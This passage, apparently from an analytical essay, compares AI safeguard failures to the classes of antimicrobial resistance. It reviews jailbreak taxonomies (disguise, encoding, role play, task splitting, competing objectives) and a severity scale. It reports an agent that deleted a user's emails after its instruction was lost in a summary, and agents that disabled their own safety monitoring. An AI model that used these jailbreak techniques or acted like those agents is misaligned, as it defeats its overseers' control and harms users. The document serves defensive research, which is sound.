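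The fit is imperfect, though, because a bacterium makes its own beta-lactamase, whereas a request cannot retrain a model. Someone has to do that separately, before the request is made. Retraining is also not a jailbreak, since it does not work through the prompt. The carry-over view therefore has to cover safeguard failures in general, because its best example of inactivation would not count if it covered only jailbreaks.

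### Disguise and detour

Target alteration is easier to find. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025), a paper on defending models, reports that models that refuse a harmful request often comply when it is reworded. The safeguard is still there, since the same model refuses the original version, and the model must still understand the reworded request to comply. Similarly, a gyrase mutation leaves the drug in place and the enzyme working.

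Bypass has two kinds of AI counterpart, which match the two senses in which microbiologists use the word. In the narrow sense, a substitute does the job of the target the drug blocks, as with the *sul* genes. The AI counterpart is a second model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that one developer's safeguards may become obsolete if others train equally capable models without safeguards. The first model's safeguards would still work, but a user could get the same help elsewhere.

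The University of Florida's *Drug Treatment Resistance Explained* uses the wider sense, in which a microbe finds a way around the whole blocked pathway. The AI counterpart is splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, which the forum lists as a known weakness of filters. The filter would still block the task if it appeared in one piece.

Target alteration and bypass can be hard to tell apart here, a difficulty microbiologists know from MRSA. A model that falls for a disguised request will usually still refuse the plain one, so every disguise could be described as a bypass, in which the original stays blocked while a substitute gets through. Target alteration would then no longer be a separate category. Xu and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak suggests a way to separate the two, because under it an answer is judged by the intent of the original request. A disguised request,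 correctly understood, is still a request for the forbidden thing, so it counts as the same request with an altered target. In a bypass, no single request to the guarded system is a request for the forbidden thing. A filter with perfect understanding would catch every disguise but could still miss a divided task if it examined the parts one at a time.

That test works in principle, but applying it to an actual failure requires knowing what the safeguard missed and why, which may take measurements inside the model.

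### When the safeguard has too little influence

For reduced accumulation to carry over, there must be safeguards that are intact and would recognise the request, but have too little effect where the system settles on an answer. Long conversations are the obvious candidate. The news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI as writing in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange with ChatGPT grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

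OpenAI has since worked on the problem. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates to help the chatbot respond when risk emerges gradually. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that models working alone were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

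All this fits a safeguard whose influence weakens as a conversation gets longer, but "degrade" describes a result without identifying its cause. A user's requests may also drift over a long conversation until the model no longer recognises them as ones it should refuse, which would be target alteration. Sessions that a system has summarised provide better evidence, because anyone can read the summary and check whether it still contains an instruction.

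A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which developers call its context window. An agent may fill the window in a single session. The software running the agent then usually has a model summarize the text, discards the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction, and *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that it cuts the number of tokens by 90–99%.

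In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from an inbox that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had connected it to. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. According to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, this arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that the size of the real inbox, which was far larger, had triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". When the deletions began, Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, which had no effect, and then ran to the computer where it was working.

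Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. The explanation is also Yue's own, and Yue was not sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find beforehand, but still did not know whether one remained. The lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored the messages, since those were new.

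Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation under controlled conditions. They gave an agent tools for listing, reading and deleting emails, asked it for suggestions and told it not to act until instructed. When the session passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message that prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

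The prompt to continue came only after compaction and may itself have encouraged the agent to act, which somewhat weakens the before-and-after comparison. Two further results make the lost instruction a better explanation. In the 25 of 100 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted emails in two, or 8%. In the 75 where the summary dropped it, the agent deleted emails in 28, or 37%. Wang and colleagues also reran the second half with the same summaries and mailboxes, but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. A low level of the instruction cannot fully explain the deletions in those 13 sessions.

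They then tested compaction more widely by inserting instructions of 15 kinds into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived compaction. Methods that did not use a language model to write a summary kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another.

Some of the details look very much like a problem of concentration. In one kind of session, about 90% of instructions survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as sessions grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each instruction had to share the same space with more material. Repeating an instruction up to about 30 times helped it survive, but further repetition made little difference.

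Wang and colleagues also had a small model pick out users' instructions as they arrived and keep them in a separate list, which was attached to the summary. This preserved over 90% of the instructions. In two-option tests, where guessing would score about half, the main model's compliance with the instructions rose from roughly 54% to between 93% and 96%. The instructions had evidently been sound, and the model was capable of following them, but they had been missing when it needed them, as reduced accumulation requires.

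Stronger models lose instructions as well. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The losses accumulated because each summary drew on earlier ones and nothing restored a missing rule. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three.

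The same researchers found that summaries in 44 real programming sessions kept 81% of users' instructions, far more than Wang and colleagues had found. The most likely reason is that many of these instructions described the program the user wanted, which an agent needs to know to continue. Summaries lost only 6.2% of those instructions but 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, and safeguards are usually of this second kind.

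However, losing a rule is not always what leads an agent to break it. In the rebuilding tasks, agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the causation may even run the other way, and that summaries written during forbidden work are less likely to restate the rule against it. Wang and colleagues' inbox sessions are therefore better evidence that losing an instruction changes what an agent does.

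Reduced accumulation covers both reduced entry and efflux, and instructions may also fade in two ways. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes instructions that remain in a long session but receive less of the model's attention from instructions that compaction deletes. Deletion resembles efflux quite closely, because the instruction gets in, works for a while, and then a later process removes it. Compaction also removes instructions of every kind that Wang and colleagues tried, though not all equally, much as one pump exports many unrelated drugs. Diluted attention is a looser match for reduced entry, since the instruction has already entered and only its influence has declined.

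Most of this evidence concerns instructions that users give during a session. In the software that Salle and colleagues used, the system prompt returns in full after each compaction, so only rules in the conversation could be lost. Summarizing the conversation can't delete refusal training or a filter, because neither is part of it. The evidence on refusal training is mainly OpenAI's own statement about long chats. The counterpart to reduced accumulation is therefore well supported for instructions given in the conversation, but rather thinly supported for other safeguards.

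### What if the model is the microbe?

A critic of the carry-over view can accept every case so far and still object that the result depends on who plays which part. *Interactive Alignment*, after all, casts AI agents as the bacteria. Suppose that the model is the microbe and safety training is the drug. The target is then whatever safety training changed inside the model, and further training that undoes the change has altered the target. The event that looked like the clearest example of inactivation now belongs in another class, although nothing about the event is different. Other failures move too:

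| What happens | If the request is the microbe | If the model is the microbe |
|---|---|---|
| Further training removes a model's refusals | Inactivation | Target alteration |
| A disguised request gets an answer | Target alteration | Bypass, because the model reaches the harmful answer by a route that safety training left open |
| A user turns to a model without safeguards | Bypass | None, because that model never met the drug |
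| A summary drops an instruction | Reduced accumulation | Reduced accumulation |

The second casting, which treats the agent rather than the request as the bacterium, fits lost instructions better than the first. Compaction is part of the agent's own software, as pumps are part of a bacterium, and is not part of the request. The second casting also fits cases in which nobody made a harmful request. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

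Finding an example for each class proves little if anyone may decide, after seeing the failure, which parts of the AI system correspond to which parts of the antimicrobial case. With that freedom, a critic could fill all four classes from a short list of incidents.

The natural reply is to decide in advance what each part of the analogy stands for. If the request is always the microbe, the named safeguard the drug and the recognised feature the target, each row of the table has one answer. The disagreement over MRSA similarly disappears once reviewers say what they mean by "the target". A developer would also have to say which safeguard had failed, as CARD's curators record which drug a gene acts against. This is necessary because a person who downloads a model and runs it without the company's filters has arguably removed those filters, and has arguably also moved to a system that the filters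 never covered.

The reply restores the four classes, but it requires someone to decide what counts as the drug and what counts as the microbe, which is already settled in medicine. The classes then depend partly on that decision and partly on how the safeguards failed. Another writer could assign the roles differently, be just as consistent, and get a different count.

The comparison also loses some of its appeal if the request is treated as the microbe. *Interactive Alignment* draws lessons from the plasmids that spread resistance, and from low doses of antibiotics, which favour resistant strains without stopping susceptible ones. Those lessons depend on the microbe persisting and being able to pass something on. A request does neither, although people can save and share one.

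The inbox accident is a more awkward case because it is the best-documented example of reduced accumulation but involved no harmful request. The user had a large inbox, and the agent acted too soon. To keep the example, a supporter of the mapping has to widen "request" to mean any step the safeguard should have stopped, including one the agent takes unprompted. That definition also covers the monitoring incidents, so the microbe is sometimes a person's question and sometimes the model's own behaviour. Fixing what each part stands for was supposed to remove that ambiguity.

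## The case for sorting failures by cause, technique or severity

AI researchers already classify safeguard failures by the flaw in training that made them possible, by the attacker's technique, or by how much harm could follow. None of these schemes requires deciding which part of an AI system corresponds to the microbe. People who use them can fairly ask what four classes from microbiology would add.

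### By cause

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the best-known classification by cause in *Jailbroken*. They traced jailbreaks to two flaws in how developers train models, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can combine a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that the model can't easily follow while also refusing. The model then has to fall short on at least one goal, and sometimes that goal is avoiding harm.

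Wei and colleagues think the fault lies in the formula that training optimises. Their example is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. In outline, training pushes the model to maximise

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where the reward is higher for answers that people prefer, and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Safety counts only through the reward. The other two terms pull the model back towards what it did before, so safety has to be traded against them even when training goes exactly to plan. A bigger model trained on the same formula faces the same trade-off.

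Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than its general training. The model may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual form, such as a simple code, without having been trained to refuse requests in that form. Scale can make this worse, because a larger model can interpret more forms. GPT-3.5 Turbo could make little sense of requests in one common text encoding, while the more capable GPT-4 could interpret many of them and complied with about a third.

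To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on those two models and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They began with 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, which the companies had already used to guide training. They labelled each output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. When they put the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude none. Simple techniques typically worked on about half the requests or fewer. Combinations of techniques worked far more often, with top success rates of 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tested the three strongest methods on 317 new requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

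Those models are long out of date, so the figures are now of historical interest. The standard was also loose, since an answer counted if it was on topic, whether or not it was correct.

Wei and colleagues tested one proposed cause, a conflict between instructions and refusal, by comparing two of their attacks with near-copies that removed it. On GPT-4, one attack fell from 7 successes in 32 to 2, and the other from 8 to none. The counts are small, but they suggest that the conflict made the attacks succeed. Mismatched generalisation has weaker support. Neither company had published its safety training data, so Wei and colleagues had to infer, partly from the models' failures on certain forms of request, that the data left those forms out.

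Their best argument for looking past technique is based on Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. It even refused a harmless question framed as role play. Other methods still got it to answer all 32 requests, because Anthropic had blocked one technique without fixing either underlying flaw.

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) described the two causes as regions on a map. They suppose that one can score any response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. The text a model first learns from covers the whole map, but the examples used in later training cover only patches of it, some helpful and some harmful. Competing objectives occur where the two kinds of patch overlap, and mismatched generalisation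 occurs where there is no patch.

They add a third cause, lack of robustness. Some parts of the harmful patch have so few training examples that a small change to the text, which would make no difference to a human reader, can switch the model from refusing to complying. A fourth category, mixed attacks, covers attacks that exploit more than one of the three causes.

Including a mixed category is honest, but it rather weakens the case for sorting by cause. The category holds ten published sets of attacks, including those in *Jailbroken*. Eight exploit two causes and two exploit all three. Peláez-González and colleagues also call mixed attacks the most persistent threat, so the attacks that defenders have most reason to worry about are the hardest to assign to a single cause.

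Researchers can attribute even a simple attack to different causes. Wei and colleagues classify replacing sensitive words with synonyms as mismatched generalisation, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as lack of robustness. The two causes differ in whether safety training missed such inputs or covered them too thinly, and outsiders seldom have the data to find out. Microbiologists have a similar problem classifying PBP2a, the extra wall-building enzyme in MRSA, although they agree on what it does.

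Researchers still use the two original causes because they are handy for comparing defences. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a new jailbreak detector with 19 existing ones. It marks 18 of the 19 as able to handle attacks that exploit competing objectives, but only 10 as able to handle those that exploit mismatched generalisation. A list of individual attacks would have shown that gap less clearly, and it would have needed a new entry for every new technique.

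Some of the 19 are separate filters, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Zhang and colleagues mark as handling both kinds. But these marks describe weaknesses in the main model that a filter can make up for, not how an attacker gets past the filter itself.

Competing objectives can hardly explain the failures of a filter trained only to judge text, because such a filter has no user to help. A general-purpose model instructed to act as a filter might be different. Mismatched generalisation fits better, since a filter can miss text that looks unlike its training examples. Wei and colleagues also mention that a filter less capable than the main model may be unable to read a request that the model can. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call "safety-capability parity". Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe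 is a partial exception, because it is very simple but works from the activity of a model that has already interpreted the request.

Other filter failures lie outside the scheme. Anthropic's early output filter had trouble with answers that looked harmless without the user's question, a problem caused by missing information rather than by the main model's training. This is a large gap, since Sharma and colleagues' tests suggest that filters provide most of the protection against deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards.

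### By technique

The practical argument for sorting by technique is that anyone who can read the conversation can apply the labels. A defender usually has a record of the conversation but no access to the training data. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) add a second argument in *Guarding the Guardrails*. Many filters sort text by type of harm, such as violence or fraud. If an attacker steers a model step by step, the early steps contain no harm to detect, but they may already show a recognisable technique.

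Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven types:

- logprob-based attacks, which search for effective wording using signals such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words
- shuffle-based attacks, which make small edits to the surface of the text
- LLM-based attacks, in which another language model writes and refines the request
- multi-round attacks, which build up over a conversation
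- flaw-based attacks, which exploit a particular model's weak spots, such as its handling of some languages
- strategy-based attacks, which rely on framing that a person has devised
- template-based attacks, which generate variations on a stock of complete prompts

The types are based on different criteria. "Logprob-based", "LLM-based" and "template-based" describe how the attacker arrives at the wording. "Flaw-based" describes why the wording works. "Multi-round" and "shuffle-based" describe what the attack looks like. If a person and a language model each came up with the same disguised request, the person's attack would be strategy-based and the model's would be LLM-based, even though the same safeguard failed for the same reason.

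Sorting each attack by its "dominant mechanism" doesn't solve this, because a search method and a weakness in the model are different kinds of thing, and one attack can involve both. Xu and colleagues also record, in separate columns, what access an attack needs, whether it depends on feedback and whether it uses a helper model. These columns already cover how an attacker finds the wording, but the catalogue uses the same information again to define some of the types.

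Their explanation of why some types are common shows the same mixture. Logprob-based, strategy-based and LLM-based attacks make up about two thirds of the 34 in the catalogue. Xu and colleagues say that logprob-based attacks are common because the signals make searching efficient, and LLM-based attacks because they save human effort. Those are reasons for attackers to prefer a method. Xu and colleagues give a reason for the safeguard to fail only for strategy-based attacks, where they say that models tend to be helpful and follow instructions. This is the same cause as competing objectives.

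Microbiologists classify the origin of resistance separately from its mechanism. Listing "acquired on a plasmid" as a fifth mechanism beside "destroys the drug" would be a mistake. The boundaries between the four microbial classes are unclear in places, but all four are based on the same criterion, how the microbe resists the drug, which is an advantage over the seven types.

Giarrusso and colleagues come closer to this standard. They set out to group attacks by the mechanism that gets past the safeguards, and arrived at seven families, each with two further levels of detail possible beneath it:

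- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation, in which the user claims special authority over the model
- persuasion, which has no obvious equivalent among microbes
- cognitive overload, which buries the harmful part in distracting or complicated material
- encoding and obfuscation
- goal conflict
- data poisoning, which here means corrupting the conversation with false premises or bad examples, not corrupting the training data

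Giarrusso and colleagues link two of their seven families to causes identified by Wei and colleagues. They equate goal conflict with competing objectives and say that obfuscation works through mismatched generalisation. They make no such link for the other five families. Impersonation, for example, is a style of request that may work for several reasons. They also note that the families overlap, since instructions hidden inside innocent-looking material often combine obfuscation with cognitive overload.

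Giarrusso and colleagues treat attacks that a computer has discovered automatically as an "orthogonal dimension", separate from the seven families. Xu and colleagues blur this distinction. It doesn't quite hold in practice. When an attack relied mainly on a ready-made trigger of this kind, Giarrusso and colleagues labelled it automatic instead of giving it a family, even though their obfuscation family has a subcategory that includes such triggers.

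The researchers tried the scheme on real conversations. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each spent two hours trying to get past the safeguards of Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model. Their nine tasks ranged from drawing out harmful information to making the model reveal a secret word. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by hand. The attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%).

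| Label | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Automatic attacks | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

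The order of the families is less informative than it looks. Most dialogues have more than one label, so the counts in the table add up to 2,457 for 1,364 dialogues. A success in a dialogue with three labels counts three times, and nobody can tell which technique caused it. The tasks also differed in difficulty. Attempts to get round an arbitrary restriction succeeded 48% of the time, which skewed the overall results.

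Obfuscation came last among the families, which seems surprising given the results in *Jailbroken*. This may be because Minerva-7B is a small model. If it can't understand a disguised request, it can't give a useful answer, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow encoded requests that GPT-4 could read. A technique's success rate may therefore depend as much on the model as on the technique.

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether the list helps with detection. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks and asked whether the user was attempting one. It detected 60 (65.9%) without the list and 71 (78.0%) with it. Thirteen detections were new and two were lost, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But because all 91 conversations were jailbreaks, a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether the list made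 GPT-5 better at telling attacks from innocent conversations or just more likely to flag any conversation.

GPT-5 did much worse when it had to name the techniques. On average it found 22% of the families that the human annotators had marked, and 26% when given the list with definitions. At the next level of detail, it found 14% and 20%. The task was hard because GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to make the model comply in its next reply. Still, one test of a classification is whether two informed judges put the same failure in the same class, and even with the definitions, a capable model mostly did not agree with the people who wrote them.

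### By severity

The mechanism of the bypass hardly mattered in a June 2026 disagreement between the US government and Anthropic. On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the government put the model under export controls because it had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past the safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

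Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of how to exploit one. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote on 26 June that the exact severity was still contested. The dispute was about how much capability the failure had made available, so a correct diagnosis of why the safeguards had failed would not have settled it.

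Anthropic has since drafted a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers cybersecurity only. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
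- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to represent several times more danger than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level if it seems to understate the risk, but can't lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated CJS-4, and a harmless exercise like those in common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

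Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In another of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can, and the jailbreak counts as serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, because every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but Anthropic says "the level changes because the baseline moved".

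A classification by mechanism can't separate those two cases and isn't meant to. Someone deciding whether to wake the engineers at night needs to know what an attacker can now do, which may be clear long before anybody knows why the safeguard failed. The closest medical equivalent is the clinical breakpoint, which also depends on facts from outside the microbe. If a committee moves a breakpoint, a strain can be reclassified from susceptible to resistant without any change in the bacteria.

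Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch. To judge that, reviewers still need some idea of the mechanism behind the failure, which the four axes don't describe.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written by a security practitioner, criticizes the scale by comparing it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies because the scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak scale could be dropped for similar reasons. The same technique is a small problem in a customer-service chatbot and a large one in an agent that controls live infrastructure, but the four axes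 don't account for where the model is running.

Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should own a scale that grades their own products. It would prefer an outside body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that has been working on a broader scoring system for AI. (The writer is a founding member of that project.) The worry has some force, because Anthropic's own defence in June rested on capability gain, the axis that can end the scoring by itself. Capability gain may well be the right thing to measure, but that is a good reason for an outside body to measure it.

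### The schemes side by side

A developer can use more than one of these schemes. CARD's curators label each resistance gene in several ways, and a jailbreak record could likewise include a cause, a technique and a severity level. The four microbial classes are the most direct alternative to sorting by cause, since both are meant to explain why a safeguard failed.

In the table below, the request corresponds to the microbe and the safeguard to the drug. The placements under the microbial classes follow from those roles and appear in no published scheme. The severity column shows only whether Anthropic's scale applies, because failures in the same family can differ in severity. For example, a disguised request may unlock something trivial or disastrous.

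| Failure | Cause in training | Xu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Severity scale | Microbial class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised or encoded request | Mismatched generalisation or lack of robustness | Flaw or shuffle | Encoding and obfuscation | Applies | Target alteration |
| Instructions that conflict with refusal | Competing objectives | Strategy | Goal conflict | Applies | **None**, unless reduced accumulation is stretched |
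| Role play and fiction | Competing objectives | Strategy | Impersonation and fiction | Applies | Target alteration or **none** |
| Trigger text found by automatic search | Lack of robustness | Logprob | Automatic, or obfuscation | Applies | **Two**: target alteration or reduced accumulation |
| Gradual escalation over a conversation | Unsettled | Multi-round | Data poisoning | Applies | **Two**: target alteration or reduced accumulation |
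| Harmful task divided into parts | Mismatched generalisation or none | Strategy | Cognitive overload | Applies | **Two**: bypass or target alteration |
| Instruction lost when software summarises a session | None | None | None | Does not apply | Reduced accumulation |
| Further training that removes refusals | None | Excluded | None | Does not apply | Inactivation |
| User turns to a model without safeguards | None | None | None | Does not apply, but lowers the capability gain of other jailbreaks | Bypass |
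| Harmful text released after a filter has correctly flagged it | None | None | None | Applies if a jailbreak produced the text | **None** |

Conflicting instructions are the most troublesome row for the carry-over view, because they are the standard example of competing objectives. The safeguard is intact and the model may recognise the request, which rules out inactivation and target alteration. It isn't bypass either, because the user has asked the guarded model directly for the forbidden content. The remaining mechanism, reduced accumulation, fits only loosely. If a drug's concentration stands for the safeguard's influence on the answer, that influence was too low. But when a cell pumps out a drug, the drug's level falls, whereas here the push towards refusal may be as strong as ever but outweighed by a competing objective.

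Role play has the same problem. A story that hides the purpose of a request is a disguise, which makes it a case of target alteration. If the model detects the purpose and complies anyway, the failure belongs with conflicting instructions. The transcript may look the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers have found separate patterns of activity inside models for harmfulness and for refusal, and these might distinguish the two cases.

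The classification of automatically discovered triggers and gradual escalation is uncertain for a similar reason. The safeguard may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and had too little effect. The classification of a divided task depends on what the model receives. If the model handles each part separately, no single request is forbidden and the case is bypass. If it puts the parts back together before answering, it has received the whole request in disguise.

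Only disguise, of the six kinds of attack through the prompt, clearly fits a single microbial class. Lost instructions, retraining and the switch to an unguarded model also fit one class each, but the lists of causes and techniques both omit them. Their designers reasonably left these failures out because they were studying jailbreaks, and these are not jailbreaks. The microbial classes therefore cover more kinds of failure, but they are clearest where diagnosis is easiest. For example, when a model stops refusing after its refusal training is removed, the cause is obvious without a theory of resistance.

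## Whether microbes are the right comparison for attackers who plan

Unlike bacteria that resist penicillin, people who attack an AI safeguard have often studied what they are trying to defeat. They read about earlier attempts, try something, look at the reply and try again. Some researchers prefer to draw lessons from computer security because it also deals with human adversaries.

### The argument for computer security

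*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes safety training as an arms race familiar to security engineers. Somebody finds a jailbreak, the developer trains the model against it, and somebody finds another. The race favours attackers because a new prompt takes almost no effort to write, while a new defence takes real work and often fails against other kinds of attack. Developers can also be slow to respond. One short, widely known instruction overrode system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

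Their closest comparison is with memory corruption, in which an attacker's input overwrites parts of memory that a program needs to run. Older programming languages such as C allow this because they do not firmly separate the user's data from the program's own. Language models have a similar weakness, since the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one string. Decades of patching have not ended memory errors, which make up about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year. The lasting solutions are to use a language that rules the errors out or to prove mathematically that a program has none.

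Williams-King and colleagues recommend that AI developers learn from this by keeping instructions strictly separate from user text, designing for safety from the start, and working towards systems that come with a proof of safety or at least a calculated limit on the probability of harm. They predict that attackers will keep winning until then. They concede that the most important proofs would have to cover things like human intentions, which are hard to state formally.

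In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini drew a similar lesson from image recognition. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. A change too small for people to notice can make a model label a cat as guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers wrote over 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years and made very limited progress. Carlini demonstrated this on a defence that had appeared at a leading security conference. The defended model labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 5% under attack after Carlini changed one character in the attack's code.

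Carlini expects defences for language models to be harder to test than those for images. With images, researchers can define success exactly and search for failures automatically, so Carlini could check a new defence in two days, but nobody has a formula for "gives dangerous instructions". When asked whether text might still be easier to defend because it offers attackers far fewer possible inputs, Carlini said it might, but nobody would be able to tell. Carlini advised choosing a safety problem that can be solved without first solving adversarial examples.

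Later evidence partly supports this pessimism. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. But Sharma and colleagues' filters, which were added to an existing model, held out against thousands of hours of attack in their first trial, so safeguards added late can still make attacks much harder.

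Neither comparison provides a replacement for the four microbial classes. Security has its own classifications. Williams-King and colleagues describe ATLAS, from the research organisation MITRE, which lists the stages of an attack on a machine-learning system, such as gathering information and gaining initial access. That helps a defender decide where to look for an attack in progress, but it doesn't explain why a particular safeguard failed.

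### What biology has offered so far

Stewart's 2023 study for the research group AI Impacts covers the history of resistance rather than its mechanisms. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make their microbes resistant. Doctors had already seen resistant *S. aureus* infections in 1942, during early trials. Within a few years of the drug's general release, most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals were resistant, and by the late 1960s more than 80% were resistant both inside and outside hospitals. Stewart dates the start of the urgent problem to about then, at least 20 years after Fleming's warning.

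Stewart compares this history with AI risk on timing, novelty, scientific concern, the complexity of the prediction, and feedback, meaning the chance to make mistakes and learn from them. Feedback is one of the clearest differences, and Stewart concludes that people fighting resistance had much better feedback than people working on the risks of advanced AI. Scientists quickly learned from laboratory experiments how resistance worked. Governments learned more slowly. The British Parliament allowed antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, but an official report did not call for a partial ban until 1969. Resistance also grew slowly, however, so even a 16-year delay left time to avoid the worst.

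That conclusion doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. A developer can try a reported jailbreak on its own model and test a fix against it, as Anthropic did with the method Amazon's researchers found. When feedback fails, the cause may be ordinary. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of Grok, and received only an automated response.

In another biological proposal, *R²AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the AI system to a body with an immune system and the threats to germs. "Resistance" is therefore a strength of the defender, whereas in microbiology it is a strength of the microbe. They use the word for withstanding known threats, and "resilience" for recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting. In their design, a fast model responds in real time, a slower one checks and reasons, and a "safety wind tunnel" subjects the system to simulated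 attacks. The results feed into the next version. They argued for this approach again in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*.

The argument works by induction. If a system starts within a verified safety margin and every update keeps it there, it stays safe as it becomes more capable. If it leaves the margin anyway, the developers stop, redefine the margin and rebuild from a new verified checkpoint. The weak point is verification, because Carlini complains that nobody knows how to check a defence for a language model.

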